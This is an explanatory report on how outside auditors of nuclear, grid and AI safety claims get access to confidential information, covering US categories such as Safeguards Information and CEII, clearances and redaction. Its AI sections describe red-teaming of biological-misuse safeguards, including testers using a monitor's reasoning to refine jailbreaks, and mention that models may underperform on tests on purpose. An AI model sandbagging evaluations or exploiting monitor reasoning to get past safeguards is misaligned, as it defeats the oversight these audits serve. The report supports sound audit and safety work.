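# Access to confidential safety information in external audits of nuclear, grid and AI technology

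## Why outside auditors need information the public cannot have

In an external safety audit, outsiders check an organisation's claims that its technology is safe. Much of the evidence for such claims in nuclear power, the electric grid and advanced artificial intelligence is confidential. This includes the guard rota at a reactor, the substation whose loss would black out a region, and the wording that gets a chatbot to explain how to culture a pathogen. Publishing this evidence would let everyone check the claims, but it would also help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Governments and companies therefore let a few outsiders read it under a set of rules, called an access regime. The United States has legal categories for information shared this way, such as Safeguards Information for the physical security of nuclear sites and Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information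 (CEII) for weak points in energy systems.

### A test of biological safeguards

In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had built to stop its models from helping anyone create a biological weapon. Its staff were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past the safeguards whatever the question. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them things no customer has: prototypes of the safeguard systems, versions of the model with certain guardrails removed, the internal guidance that defines biological misuse, and the chain of thought (the written intermediate reasoning) of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some defences, including the system that bans suspicious accounts.

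A tester whom the company bans after twenty bad prompts learns that bans work, but learns little about whether the filter would have stopped someone with more accounts. With bans turned off, the tester can attack the filter by itself. Access to the monitor's written reasoning can also show why an attack narrowly failed, which helps the tester improve the next attempt. UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, OpenAI made repairs, and testing resumed. By the end, developing a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warning flags, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded. This account comes from OpenAI, including the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

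Other testers ask for similar access. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing an OpenAI model's biological knowledge with the company's content filters disabled.

An outside auditor needs the test records to confirm to the public that an AI model's safeguards withstand expert attack. These records contain working attack prompts, the model's hazardous answers, and the design of the filters, which a rival would like to copy. If the auditor also checks whether the safeguards catch real attempts as well as staged ones, the records will include customers' conversations. Nobody could publish the records unredacted, and separating the different kinds of sensitive material is hard because a single transcript can contain all of them.

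Auditors cannot rely on attacking the product from outside either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where roughly 50,000 contractors could converse with its models and rate the answers. A single software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no flagged conversations from those platforms. An outsider testing the public chatbot during those eleven months would not have detected the gap.

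Anthropic later ran a Claude model over every human turn from the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from attack exercises, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. These findings are reassuring if true, but an auditor would need the configuration history and the transcripts to confirm them.

### What counts as an audit

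People use the word "audit" widely and loosely. In early December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each pledged to the White House that they would hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit more narrowly, as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, done to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. In the paper's terms, measuring a model's knowledge of virology is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when the auditor uses it to tell outsiders whether they can rely on a company's claim. UK AISI's work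 with OpenAI was similar to an audit but closer to joint repair, because the testers helped to improve what they were testing. From here on, "auditor" means any person or body outside the audited organisation that checks its safety claims, whether a firm, a charity or a public institute.

A regulator's inspectors typically have the legal power to demand entry and documents, and the regulator can fine the operator or stop the work. An auditor produces an opinion, using whatever access the holder (the organisation that possesses the information) chooses to grant or is legally required to grant. Inspection and auditing overlap when a regulator orders a company to hire an auditor and then acts on the result.

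Publication, unlike an auditor's confidential access, also gives the evidence itself to everybody. Two reviews of Anthropic's work show how access affects what a reviewer can assess. MCNAIR used public evidence alone to examine the company's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Its reviewers could object that the tests relied on very few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. The objection is a good one, but a reader without the experts' notes cannot tell whether three were enough. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by another model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could therefore give the public its view of the argument and describe the redactions.

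Brundage and colleagues think companies should publish more, but still expect non-public evidence to matter more with time. A company may run its most dangerous systems only in-house. It may also publish less about threats because the details help attackers, as companies already do with parts of their analysis of chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Models may also come to perform badly on tests on purpose, which would make their answers alone poor evidence. Some of the paper's co-writers work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI models, so they have some stake in the demand for audits, but the point about in-house systems holds regardless. Anthropic's August disclosures covered an internal model that is somewhat more capable than its released ones and that, The Next Web reported, the company has no plans to release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to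 March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise, begun in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave outsiders access to their most capable internal models. Without such an arrangement, nobody outside those companies could have tested the models.

### Four parties and four questions

The holder of confidential information wants a favourable verdict that people believe, while revealing as few secrets as possible. These aims conflict, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) shows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish,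 for fear of losing trade secrets. In principle, a company can leave the findings alone and still insist on removing its secrets, provided that somebody can tell the secrets from the findings.

The auditor wants enough access to put its name to a conclusion, and the freedom to report bad news. It also wants to be invited back, which can conflict with that freedom when the holder of the information chooses the auditor. The regulator needs facts firm enough to act on, but does not want to be the source of a leak. Most members of the public will never read the evidence and could not interpret it if they did, so they need a reason to trust those who have read it. Any information published for them would also reach the holder's competitors and potential attackers.

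Whoever writes an access regime has to settle four questions among these parties:

1. What do the rules protect? In the biological case the attack prompts certainly need protection, and the bare fact that a test took place does not. The share of attacks that succeeded is open to argument.
2. Who may see it? The virologist on the audit team needs the model's answers and has no use for the source code of the filter.
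3. Where and how may they read it? The records might go to the auditor's own computers, or stay on one machine in the company's office.
4. What may the readers say afterwards, and who has the last word on the text?

The answers depend on one another. A holder can show more to an auditor who cannot take anything out of the room, and an auditor who will publish only a yes or a no can ask for more than one who plans to publish examples. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends three principles that bear mainly on the second and third questions: give each person the least access the task requires, share as little data as possible, and set a time limit. Its first recommendation is that security concerns should not get in the way of safety-critical evaluation, so RUSI does not offer these controls as grounds for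 refusing access.

### Three grounds for withholding

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, lists reasons the company may redact parts of a published risk report, including legal duties (such as national-security restrictions), intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Privacy matters for customers' conversations, but an auditor's conclusion seldom depends on who a particular customer was. The hard disputes concern public danger, national security and commercial value. People often describe all three as "sensitive", although secrecy protects different people in each case and calls for different precautions.

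Information is a public danger if it would help somebody do harm, as a working jailbreak would. The victims would be third parties, so the holder has no right to waive the protection for them. The test is whether a capable attacker would gain anything from the document that is not already easy to find. A jailbreak may become harmless once the company has fixed the flaw it exploits, but a method for making a pathogen more transmissible stays dangerous.

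Governments decide what information to restrict on grounds of national security. The restrictions can cover facts of no use to any terrorist, such as how much an intelligence service knows about another state's weapons programme. Disclosing restricted information may be a crime, and its holder and an auditor cannot lift the restriction by agreeing between themselves.

Keeping information secret for its commercial value protects the holder's own interest, because disclosure would save a rival money or time. The holder can waive this protection whenever it likes, and the secret becomes less valuable as competitors catch up.

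Information about a model's risk can also be commercially sensitive, and this overlap is greatest for the information auditors most need. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automated research plausibly accounts for much of it, as a threshold that calls for stronger protections. The evidence on whether it has crossed that threshold is the speed of its own research, which is also what a competitor would most like to know. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

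It helps to separate the reasons for confidentiality because different parties are suited to judge each one. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, decides what is too hazardous to publish by consulting a standing list of material that models should refuse to provide, or academics, civil society and governments, or both. The developer may point out confidential business information before publication, but has no authority to remove unfavourable results. Each reason also calls for different precautions. One measure under discussion for embedded evaluation, in which outside staff work inside an AI company, would bar those staff from working at another company at the same time. This would protect commercial secrets but would not stop a weapons recipe from leaking.

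### Disclosure law and private promises

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone request records that a public body holds, and require that body to justify a refusal. The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 has nine exemptions, including those for properly classified information on defence and foreign policy, trade secrets and confidential commercial information supplied by a company, and anything that another statute tells the agency to withhold. Only law-enforcement records are exempt simply because releasing them could endanger the public. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Navy could not use the exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold maps of how far explosions at a munitions depot would reach. The Navy would have to find another exemption or ask Congress for one. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information whose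 release would be likely to endanger health or safety, unless the public interest favours release. Neither law generally covers a private company's own files, but if the company gives documents to a regulator, people can request them from the regulator, and the company has to rely on the exemptions to keep them confidential.

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An owner that shows its methods to outsiders without conditions may lose the right to sue anyone who copies them. For this reason, Anthropic reserves the option to redact passages even from the external reviewer's copy if sharing them would endanger its legal right to treat them as confidential, though it expects this to be uncommon.

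The usual condition for access is a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which the reader promises not to reveal what the holder shows them. Brundage and colleagues consider these agreements useful, for instance when a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site. On its own, however, an agreement is weak protection. A court can award damages after a leak, but it cannot make a pathogen protocol secret again. The contract also does not bind a thief who breaks into the auditor's computer, and signing it is no evidence that the auditor is careful or honest.

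The companies seem to know that a promise of confidentiality is not enough, since the measures Reuters described include having employees watch embedded teams as they work. Staff also owe their employers confidentiality, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). If the allegation is true, the dismissals came after the information had been shared. The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

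A confidentiality agreement can also restrict too much of what an auditor may publish. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers give auditors access, they typically use bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, so readers of the findings usually cannot tell what the auditor agreed to leave out. Agreeing to confidentiality also does not entitle the auditor to see anything. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk. An auditor who signed any agreement the company offered that month and read the whole report might still not have known to ask about those platforms.

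## How sensitive information is sorted into protected categories

The parties to a confidentiality agreement choose what it covers, but in nuclear power and the electric grid, statutes and regulations also define what information needs protection. A document's category under these rules largely determines who may read it and whether leaking it can lead to prison. Lawmakers and agencies defined the categories decades apart, for different threats, and the categories overlap. An auditor who examines a reactor together with its power supply may well find three or four of them in one file.

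### State secrets and atomic secrets

A 2009 presidential order, Executive Order 13526, sets out the general US system for classifying state secrets. An authorised official may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if it concerns one of eight subjects and its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage" and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". The eight subjects include government programmes for safeguarding nuclear material, and vulnerabilities of infrastructure that bear on national security. A utility's own engineering study does not qualify unless the government has some control over it.

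The official must set a date or event that ends the secrecy, normally within ten years and at most twenty-five, though agencies can get exemptions to keep information secret for longer. Someone with authorised access who thinks a marking is wrong can challenge it within the agency and then appeal to an interagency panel. Outsiders can request a declassification review.

Companies licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may hold classified information at the Confidential and Secret levels, but never Top Secret, under part 95 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data*. An auditor who works only from an operator's files will therefore not see the most sensitive threat intelligence.

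The Atomic Energy Act makes information Restricted Data by its subject alone, without any official's decision. The category covers three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. Information on these subjects is secret from the moment someone thinks of it or writes it down. The definition excludes whatever the government has declassified or removed from the category. Since the 1950s the government has released most civil reactor engineering, so in practice the third subject does not take in every nuclear power station. Much of the technology for enriching uranium and for naval reactors is still Restricted Data. Restricted Data has no expiry date and stays secret until the Energy Department releases it.

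The Restricted Data category can apply to people who have never seen a secret document. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, based on unclassified sources and interviews. The government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the category can lawfully bind someone who works only from public facts. The question is also open for AI. If a chatbot assembled a nuclear weapon design from its training data, it would arguably have created Restricted Data in its maker's logs, and an auditor reading those logs would be handling it.

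### Safeguards Information

A reactor's guard schedule doesn't fit either category of classified information, because a private utility writes it and it contains no weapons physics. In 1980 Congress added section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act to let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) protect such material without classifying it. The NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008) describes this material as sensitive unclassified information that is handled more like classified information than like ordinary business secrets.

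The current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information*, covers many kinds of information, including a site's security plan, alarm layouts, duress codes, patrol routes, the size and arrival times of response forces, and lists of safety equipment that a security plan identifies as vital. For site drawings and alarm layouts, it covers only features that the public could not easily discern, so the rule does not cover a fence visible from the road.

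Engineering and safety analyses qualify for protection under a separate test, only if they reveal site-specific details and their disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm to public safety or the common defence by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage. This is a demanding standard, since a pump's maintenance schedule might be mildly useful to a saboteur without its publication making sabotage significantly more likely.

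Auditors' own work can fall into the category. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it covers the parts of inspection reports, audits and evaluations that disclose uncorrected weaknesses in a security system. Once the operator has repaired a weakness, disclosure of the finding depends on an assessment that includes the effect on other plants with similar systems. For example, a finding about a gate can stay protected after the gate is fixed if other sites use the same kind of gate.

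An authorised person at the NRC or the operator decides whether information is protected, and that person's name, title and organisation go on the document's first page. Protection has no fixed term and ends when the information no longer meets the criteria, except that shipping schedules lose protection ten days after the last shipment in a series. If a party to a licensing hearing is found to have no need to know, it can ask the presiding officer to overrule that finding. A successful party gets access to the document, which stays protected. The penalties apply to anyone, licensed or not. As the NRC set out in 2008, a violation can bring civil fines, and a wilful violation is a felony.

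A milder variant, Safeguards Information–Modified Handling, grew out of orders the NRC issued after the attacks of September 2001. It covers security details about certain quantities of radioactive material, where a leak would do less harm. In November 2003, the NRC imposed protection requirements on companies that make or distribute items containing such material. The 2008 rule added the variant to the permanent regulations under what the NRC called a graded approach, in which the strictness of handling depends on the kind of licensee and the consequences of disclosure. Section 73.21 of the regulations states the general duty to protect the information, section 73.22 sets out the full requirements, and section 73.23 sets out the modified ones.

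NRC may withhold some information even when it does not meet the category's strict test. When a commenter on the 2008 rule asked whether licences listing dangerous quantities of material should be protected, NRC replied that possession limits generally do not meet the definition, but that it may withhold them anyway if disclosure could raise security concerns. That standard is far looser than a significant increase in the likelihood of sabotage.

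### The rewriting of US nuclear rules

An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The main proposal on security, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), appeared in June 2026. It would change how people send and process Safeguards Information, rather than what counts as protected. Operators could discuss this information by voice over commercial encrypted systems without the NRC first approving the encryption. They could also view it on networked computers under certain controls, whereas today it must stay on stand-alone machines. The NRC argues that the present restrictions do not suit unclassified information or a threat mainly from non-state attackers. For classified information, the proposal would delete much of part 95 because a government-wide industrial security regulation already contains the same requirements.

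A public regulation currently requires at least ten armed responders at a reactor, while the actual number at each site is Safeguards Information. NRC's proposal would remove the minimum and let each operator determine its own number and record it in the security plan. Because that plan is protected, the public would no longer have any figure for armed responders.

These changes were still pending in late October 2026, when gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that a rule on using government test data in licence applications was the first major reactor change finalised under the order. A separate "Sunset Rule", which the NRC lists as complete since January 2026, affects parts 73 and 95 by adding expiry dates to some provisions. For example, the section on who may give binding interpretations of part 95 lapses in January 2027 unless the NRC extends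 it. The section defining Safeguards Information had no expiry date as of July 2026. The definition of Restricted Data and the basis for Safeguards Information are in statute, so the NRC could not abolish either category by rewriting its rules.

Britain uses a single category, Sensitive Nuclear Information, for material that Americans would split between Restricted Data, Safeguards Information and classified national security information. The Energy Act 2013 defines it as information on uranium enrichment, plus any other kinds of information about civil nuclear activities that a minister specifies by notice because national security requires their protection. Enrichment information is thus protected because of its subject, much like Restricted Data. Each document in the category then gets an ordinary government security marking according to how sensitive it is. Having one category gives an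 auditor fewer boundaries to argue over, but it also leaves more to a minister's judgement. Intentionally or recklessly disclosing information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site carries up to seven years in prison.

### Information about the grid

Before the September 2001 attacks, anyone could read detailed drawings of pipelines, dams and power lines in the files of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of interstate energy networks. Shortly afterwards, FERC removed such documents and told people to file freedom-of-information requests instead. This was an awkward substitute because the law generally exempted this material from disclosure, and it offers no way to release a record to one trustworthy requester on condition that they keep it secret. In 2003 FERC created a new category, critical energy infrastructure information, and a separate procedure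 for people with a legitimate need to access it.

That definition survives in FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)*. It covers specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about existing or proposed critical infrastructure that meets four conditions:

- it gives details about producing, moving or distributing energy;
- it could be useful to a person planning an attack;
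- it is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act;
- it does more than give the general location.

The third condition was a weak point because FERC could protect only what some exemption already covered, and the Supreme Court's 2011 *Milner* decision narrowed one of the exemptions that agencies used for security material. Congress fixed this in December 2015 with the FAST Act, a highway-funding law. The law created a second definition, critical *electric* infrastructure information, which covers assets of the high-voltage network whose loss would harm national security, economic security, or public health or safety. It exempted this information from disclosure outright and overrode state disclosure laws. FERC's *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* (2016), usually called Order 833, merged the two definitions under one acronym and one procedure.

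A utility that files a document as CEII must justify the claim, mark the pages or passages it covers, propose how long protection should last and, where practicable, supply a redacted public version. FERC then keeps the document non-public without ruling on the claim. Its CEII Coordinator rules on it only if somebody requests the document or the commission considers releasing it. At the time of Order 833, FERC received over 7,000 such filings and about 200 requests a year. One request may cover many documents, but most claims must have gone unexamined. Environmental and recreational groups with an interest in hydropower wanted the public to be able to trigger a review when a document was filed. FERC refused, saying that reviewing every filing would overburden it and that anyone could submit a request straight away.

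A designation lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it. Even after a designation lapses, FERC treats the document as non-public until the Coordinator formally removes the protection, and people who received the document under an agreement must keep protecting it too. Removal requires a finding that disclosure could no longer help anyone impair energy infrastructure. A utility can appeal a removal and a requester can appeal a refusal, first to FERC's general counsel and then in federal court.

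Only the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the Energy Department may designate critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII), and the sanctions for leaking it apply to their staff. An auditor who obtains CEII from FERC is bound by a contract rather than by the criminal provisions that protect Safeguards Information.

Much of a utility's most sensitive material never reaches FERC. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards subject to FERC's approval, requires utilities to protect information that could help someone gain unauthorised access to the computer systems running the high-voltage grid. Under NERC's standard CIP-011, each utility must identify this material itself. Items that pose no threat on their own, such as a device name or a network address without context, do not count, but a collection of addresses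 can.

| Category | Legal basis | Test for inclusion | Who designates | Duration | Route of challenge | Penalty for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security information | Executive Order 13526 | Expected damage to national security | Authorised official | Usually 10 years, up to 25; exemptions possible | Agency, then interagency panel | Loss of job or clearance; prison under espionage law |
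| Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act | Subject matter alone | Nobody; the Energy Department can release | No limit | Proposal to the Energy Department | Up to life in prison, if meant to injure the US |
| Safeguards Information | Atomic Energy Act, section 147 | Listed security details, or a significant rise in the likelihood of theft or sabotage | Authorised person at the NRC or operator | While it meets the test | Disclosure request; hearing officer, for access only | Civil fine; felony if wilful |
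| Sensitive Nuclear Information (UK) | Energy Act 2013 | Enrichment, or a kind of information a minister specifies | Statute and minister | No fixed term | Disclosure request to a public body | Up to seven years in prison |
| CEII | Federal Power Act, section 215A | Useful for an attack, or concerns an asset whose loss would do wide harm | FERC or the Energy Department | Five years, renewable | FERC's general counsel, then court | Discipline or referral for agency staff; contract terms for others |
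| Utilities' cyber information | NERC standard CIP-011 | Could help an intruder into grid control systems | The utility | While it meets the test | None for outsiders | Fines on the utility for poor protection |

Other sectors have their own protected categories. Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information covered the security assessments that high-risk chemical plants gave the Department of Homeland Security, until Congress let the programme's authority lapse in July 2023. Sensitive Security Information protects details whose release would harm transport security, such as airport screening procedures. Protected Critical Infrastructure Information covers only material that a company gave the government voluntarily, and regulators may not use it against that company. An auditor could therefore read evidence of a fault that the regulator is barred from acting on. Categories can also overlap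 when nuclear material is transported. In the NRC's 2008 rulemaking, a commenter complained that carriers faced two sets of information rules, one from the NRC and one from the Department of Transportation. The NRC answered that a single security plan could satisfy both.

### One report under several schemes

An auditor's report on what would happen to a reactor if a nearby substation failed would contain paragraphs that differ in sensitivity. It would describe how the reactor is cooled after it shuts down and how its pumps are powered. The reactor keeps producing heat because the fission products in its fuel keep decaying, and most existing plants need electricity to run the pumps that carry this heat away. The power normally comes from the grid. If the grid fails, diesel generators take over, with batteries for instruments and controls.

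| Paragraph of the imaginary report | Safeguards Information? | CEII, if filed with FERC? | Utility's cyber information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The plant draws power from a named substation and needs it for cooling after shutdown | No | No | No |
| 2. A power-flow study shows which two transformer failures would together cut the supply | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| 3. The utility keeps its only spare transformer in a certain warehouse | No | Yes, if not publicly known | No |
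| 4. The network layout and remote-access settings of the substation's controls | No | Probably | Yes |
| 5. Which pumps and switchgear an intruder would also have to disable, and how soon the fuel would overheat | Yes | Arguably | No |
| 6. How long armed responders take to arrive if the perimeter alarms lose power | Yes | Doubtful | No |

If the auditor added an intelligence agency's warning that a foreign state had mapped the substation, the paragraph containing the warning would probably be Secret. It would then fall outside CEII, whose definition excludes classified information. None of the report is Restricted Data, because the government released this kind of reactor engineering long ago.

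The schemes differ most on paragraph 2. It describes the grid, while the nuclear test for engineering analyses depends on site-specific details of the nuclear facility. A lawyer for the operator could reply that the study shows how to deprive the plant of power, which makes sabotage easier. There is little doubt that the study meets FERC's definition, because it is detailed engineering information that would help someone plan an attack. But if the auditor sends the report to the NRC alone, the NRC cannot designate the paragraph as CEII. In 2016 the NRC asked for a generic designation that other agencies could apply, and FERC refused because the statute gives the power only to FERC and the Energy Department. FERC did add two sentences to its rule saying that other agencies may protect grid information in their custody and may consult its Coordinator. The same paragraph can therefore have a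 firm statutory exemption at FERC, while the NRC has to find its own grounds for withholding it.

FERC used an example much like paragraph 3 to explain when a location counts as protected information, though the paragraph looks harmless to a nuclear specialist. An operating transformer is in plain view, but few people may know where the spare is. An attacker who destroyed both could keep the supply down for far longer than one who destroyed only the operating transformer.

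The two regulators' tests differ in strictness when applied to paragraph 5. Suppose the paragraph also mentions that the diesels have fuel for seven days, a figure that appears in many public licensing documents. Somebody planning an attack could use that number, but publishing it again would hardly make sabotage more likely, and since it is already public, FERC could not call it exempt from disclosure. The list of pumps is different because the nuclear rule expressly names such lists.

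The auditor also cannot always classify paragraphs one at a time. Paragraph 1 is open, and so perhaps is a shortened paragraph 2 that says only that two failures would be enough. Read alongside a public map of the network, however, they might identify the transformers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, material that officials release from the Safeguards category must not reveal protected information when combined with other unprotected information. Utilities' trade associations cited the same risk in 2016 when they asked that everything about compliance with reliability standards count as CEII. FERC rejected the request as too broad, since it could make all infrastructure information secret, critical or not. Combining information is a danger, but almost any fact becomes sensitive if one assumes that the reader has enough of the others. The auditor therefore needs to name the public document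 that would reveal protected information when read with the report.

The CEII designation would need renewal after five years, while the Safeguards paragraphs would stay protected until someone decided they no longer met the test. If the utility built a second line to the plant in the meantime, paragraph 2 would describe a weakness that no longer existed.

### Overclassification and marking by portion

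Overclassification means protecting information that does not meet the test for classification, or protecting it at too high a level or for too long. The written rules forbid it. Under Executive Order 13526, officials must not classify information when they have significant doubt about the need, or to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. In Code of Federal Regulations part 95, a "violation" includes wrongly classifying information as well as exposing it.

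In practice the incentives favour secrecy. A leak is a specific event for which someone can be blamed, but readers harmed by an unnecessary restriction never learn what they missed. The person who restricts a document may also work for the company it would embarrass. An AI company that redacts its own risk report has the same incentive to withhold too much, and there is no statutory test against which anyone could check the redactions.

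In FERC's rulemaking on Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII), the electricity trader Powerex said there may be a tendency to over-designate information, at the expense of parties who need it to argue their case. A western advisory body and an Arizona utility asked for more specific criteria to limit this. FERC answered that the definitions gave adequate guidance and pointed to its fifteen years of experience with the programme. That experience is weak evidence that the definitions are adequate, because the CEII Coordinator does not check most claims unless somebody requests the document. The 7,000 filings are largely unexamined, so nobody can tell from them how many deserved protection.

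Writers usually separate sensitive from ordinary information by portion marking, which means labeling each paragraph, table or figure with its own category. Readers can then see which parts need protection, and editors can remove them. The executive order requires portion marking for national security information, and FERC requires utilities to segregate CEII from other information wherever feasible. For Safeguards Information, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a conspicuous mark at the top and bottom of each page, but requires portion marks only on cover letters in correspondence with the NRC.

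An auditor may therefore receive a sixty-page safety analysis with "Safeguards Information" on every page because of two paragraphs about pump locations. The other pages might contain nothing a saboteur could use, but the auditor cannot safely quote them without asking the operator or the NRC which two paragraphs required the marking. If the operator wrote the analysis, the auditor is asking the audited company to decide what the audit may reveal. Auditors can avoid creating the same problem in their own reports. The substation report would work better as a short public text with separate annexes for the grid study, the control network and the plant's vital equipment, each marked under the scheme that covers it.

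## Clearances, background checks and the need-to-know rule

The marking on a document determines how its holder must protect it. An auditor may read the document only if they are found to be eligible, meaning that their record gives no reason to expect a leak, and to need it for their current task. A clearance establishes only eligibility. NRC's *Access to matter classified as National Security Information and Restricted Data* lists clearance and need to know as separate conditions, and adds approved storage for readers who will be sent documents.

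The need-to-know rule exists because background checks are fallible. Investigators look at a person's past, and some people with clean pasts have gone on to sell secrets. If each reader sees only what their work requires, one spy or one stolen laptop exposes a few files instead of the whole archive. The rule causes the most difficulty for people who, as auditors often do, have to look around before they know what to ask for.

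### "L" and "Q"

The NRC grants two levels of clearance, which it calls access authorisations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access Authorization*, an "L" allows access to Confidential Restricted Data and to most national security information up to Secret. A "Q" also covers Secret Restricted Data, intelligence information and cryptographic material. Both allow access only to information the person needs to know.

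Auditors cannot apply on their own. A licensed company, its contractor or another authorised person must sign the request. The applicant completes the government's long questionnaire for national security positions and supplies two sets of fingerprints. An L clearance normally requires a Tier 3 investigation, and a Q clearance requires the deeper Tier 5. The NRC must then find that granting access will not endanger the common defence and security and is clearly consistent with the national interest. Before getting access, the applicant signs a non-disclosure agreement with the United States. A Q normally needs renewal every five years and an L every ten. Anyone who marries between renewals must report it.

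The NRC charges the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's (DCSA) fee for the investigation, plus 90.2 per cent of that fee for its own processing. In the early 2020s, DCSA charged roughly $5,000 for a Tier 5 investigation and $400 for a Tier 3. At those prices, a Q clearance costs $9,510 and an L clearance about $760. Someone with an equivalent clearance from another federal agency may pay only $95.

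Delay is usually a bigger obstacle than the fee. In late 2024 the agency took an average of about eight months to process Top Secret cases, against a government target of under four. These cases use the same Tier 5 investigation as a Q clearance. The agency had a backlog of nearly 300,000 cases, which it reported cutting by about a quarter by the following spring. An audit that has to finish within a few weeks can use only people who already have clearances.

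Keeping a clearance between audits is also difficult. The NRC ends an authorisation when the person no longer needs it, or has been away from the relevant work for 90 days. It can reinstate the authorisation within 24 months, but only if the person has stayed with the same employer. These terms suit a permanent inspectorate better than a university expert who joins one audit every other year.

### Routes without a clearance

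Safeguards Information is unclassified, so its readers need no clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations instead requires an FBI criminal records check, a finding that the person is trustworthy and reliable, and an established need to know. The finding can be based on a background check or on other means that the NRC has approved. This is much less extensive than a Tier 5 investigation, but the NRC's standard timetable has still allowed about six months for the checks when people request the information for a licensing hearing.

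Some people are exempt from the checks because of their occupation, including members of Congress, state governors, police officers and international inspectors certified by the NRC. They still have to show a need to know. For example, a governor who is only curious about the patrol routes at another state's reactor should not be given them.

FERC checks people even less. Anyone can request CEII. Requesters identify themselves and anyone they represent, then explain in writing what they will use the information for, why they cannot do the work without it, whether other information would suffice, and how long they will need it. They also sign a non-disclosure agreement. FERC invites comments from the company that submitted the document, and FERC's CEII Coordinator weighs the requester's need against the sensitivity of the material. FERC aims to answer within the period that freedom-of-information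 law allows, normally twenty working days, but an objection can delay the answer.

Because recipients undergo so little vetting, protecting the material depends mainly on the agreement they sign. FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information General Non-Disclosure Agreement* allows recipients to discuss the material only with people FERC has approved to receive the same material, and to use it only for the purpose they gave. They must report a breach within two business days, and return or destroy the material within fifteen days if the Coordinator asks. FERC may audit their compliance. Recipients also acknowledge that a violation may bring fines of up to $25,000 a day and suspension from appearing before FERC. Suspension probably matters most to energy lawyers and consultants, who make their living from such appearances.

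| | "L" or "Q" clearance | Safeguards Information | CEII from FERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the person | Tier 3 or Tier 5 investigation | FBI criminal-records check and finding of trustworthiness | Identity; no criminal-records check |
| Who decides on need | Authorised holder of the information | Holder; in hearings, the originator or NRC staff, then the presiding officer | CEII Coordinator |
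| Time | Months | Up to about six months in hearings | About a month if nobody objects |
| Cost to the applicant | About $760 for an L and $9,500 for a Q at early-2020s prices | At most a few hundred dollars | Little or nothing |

### Who decides what an auditor needs

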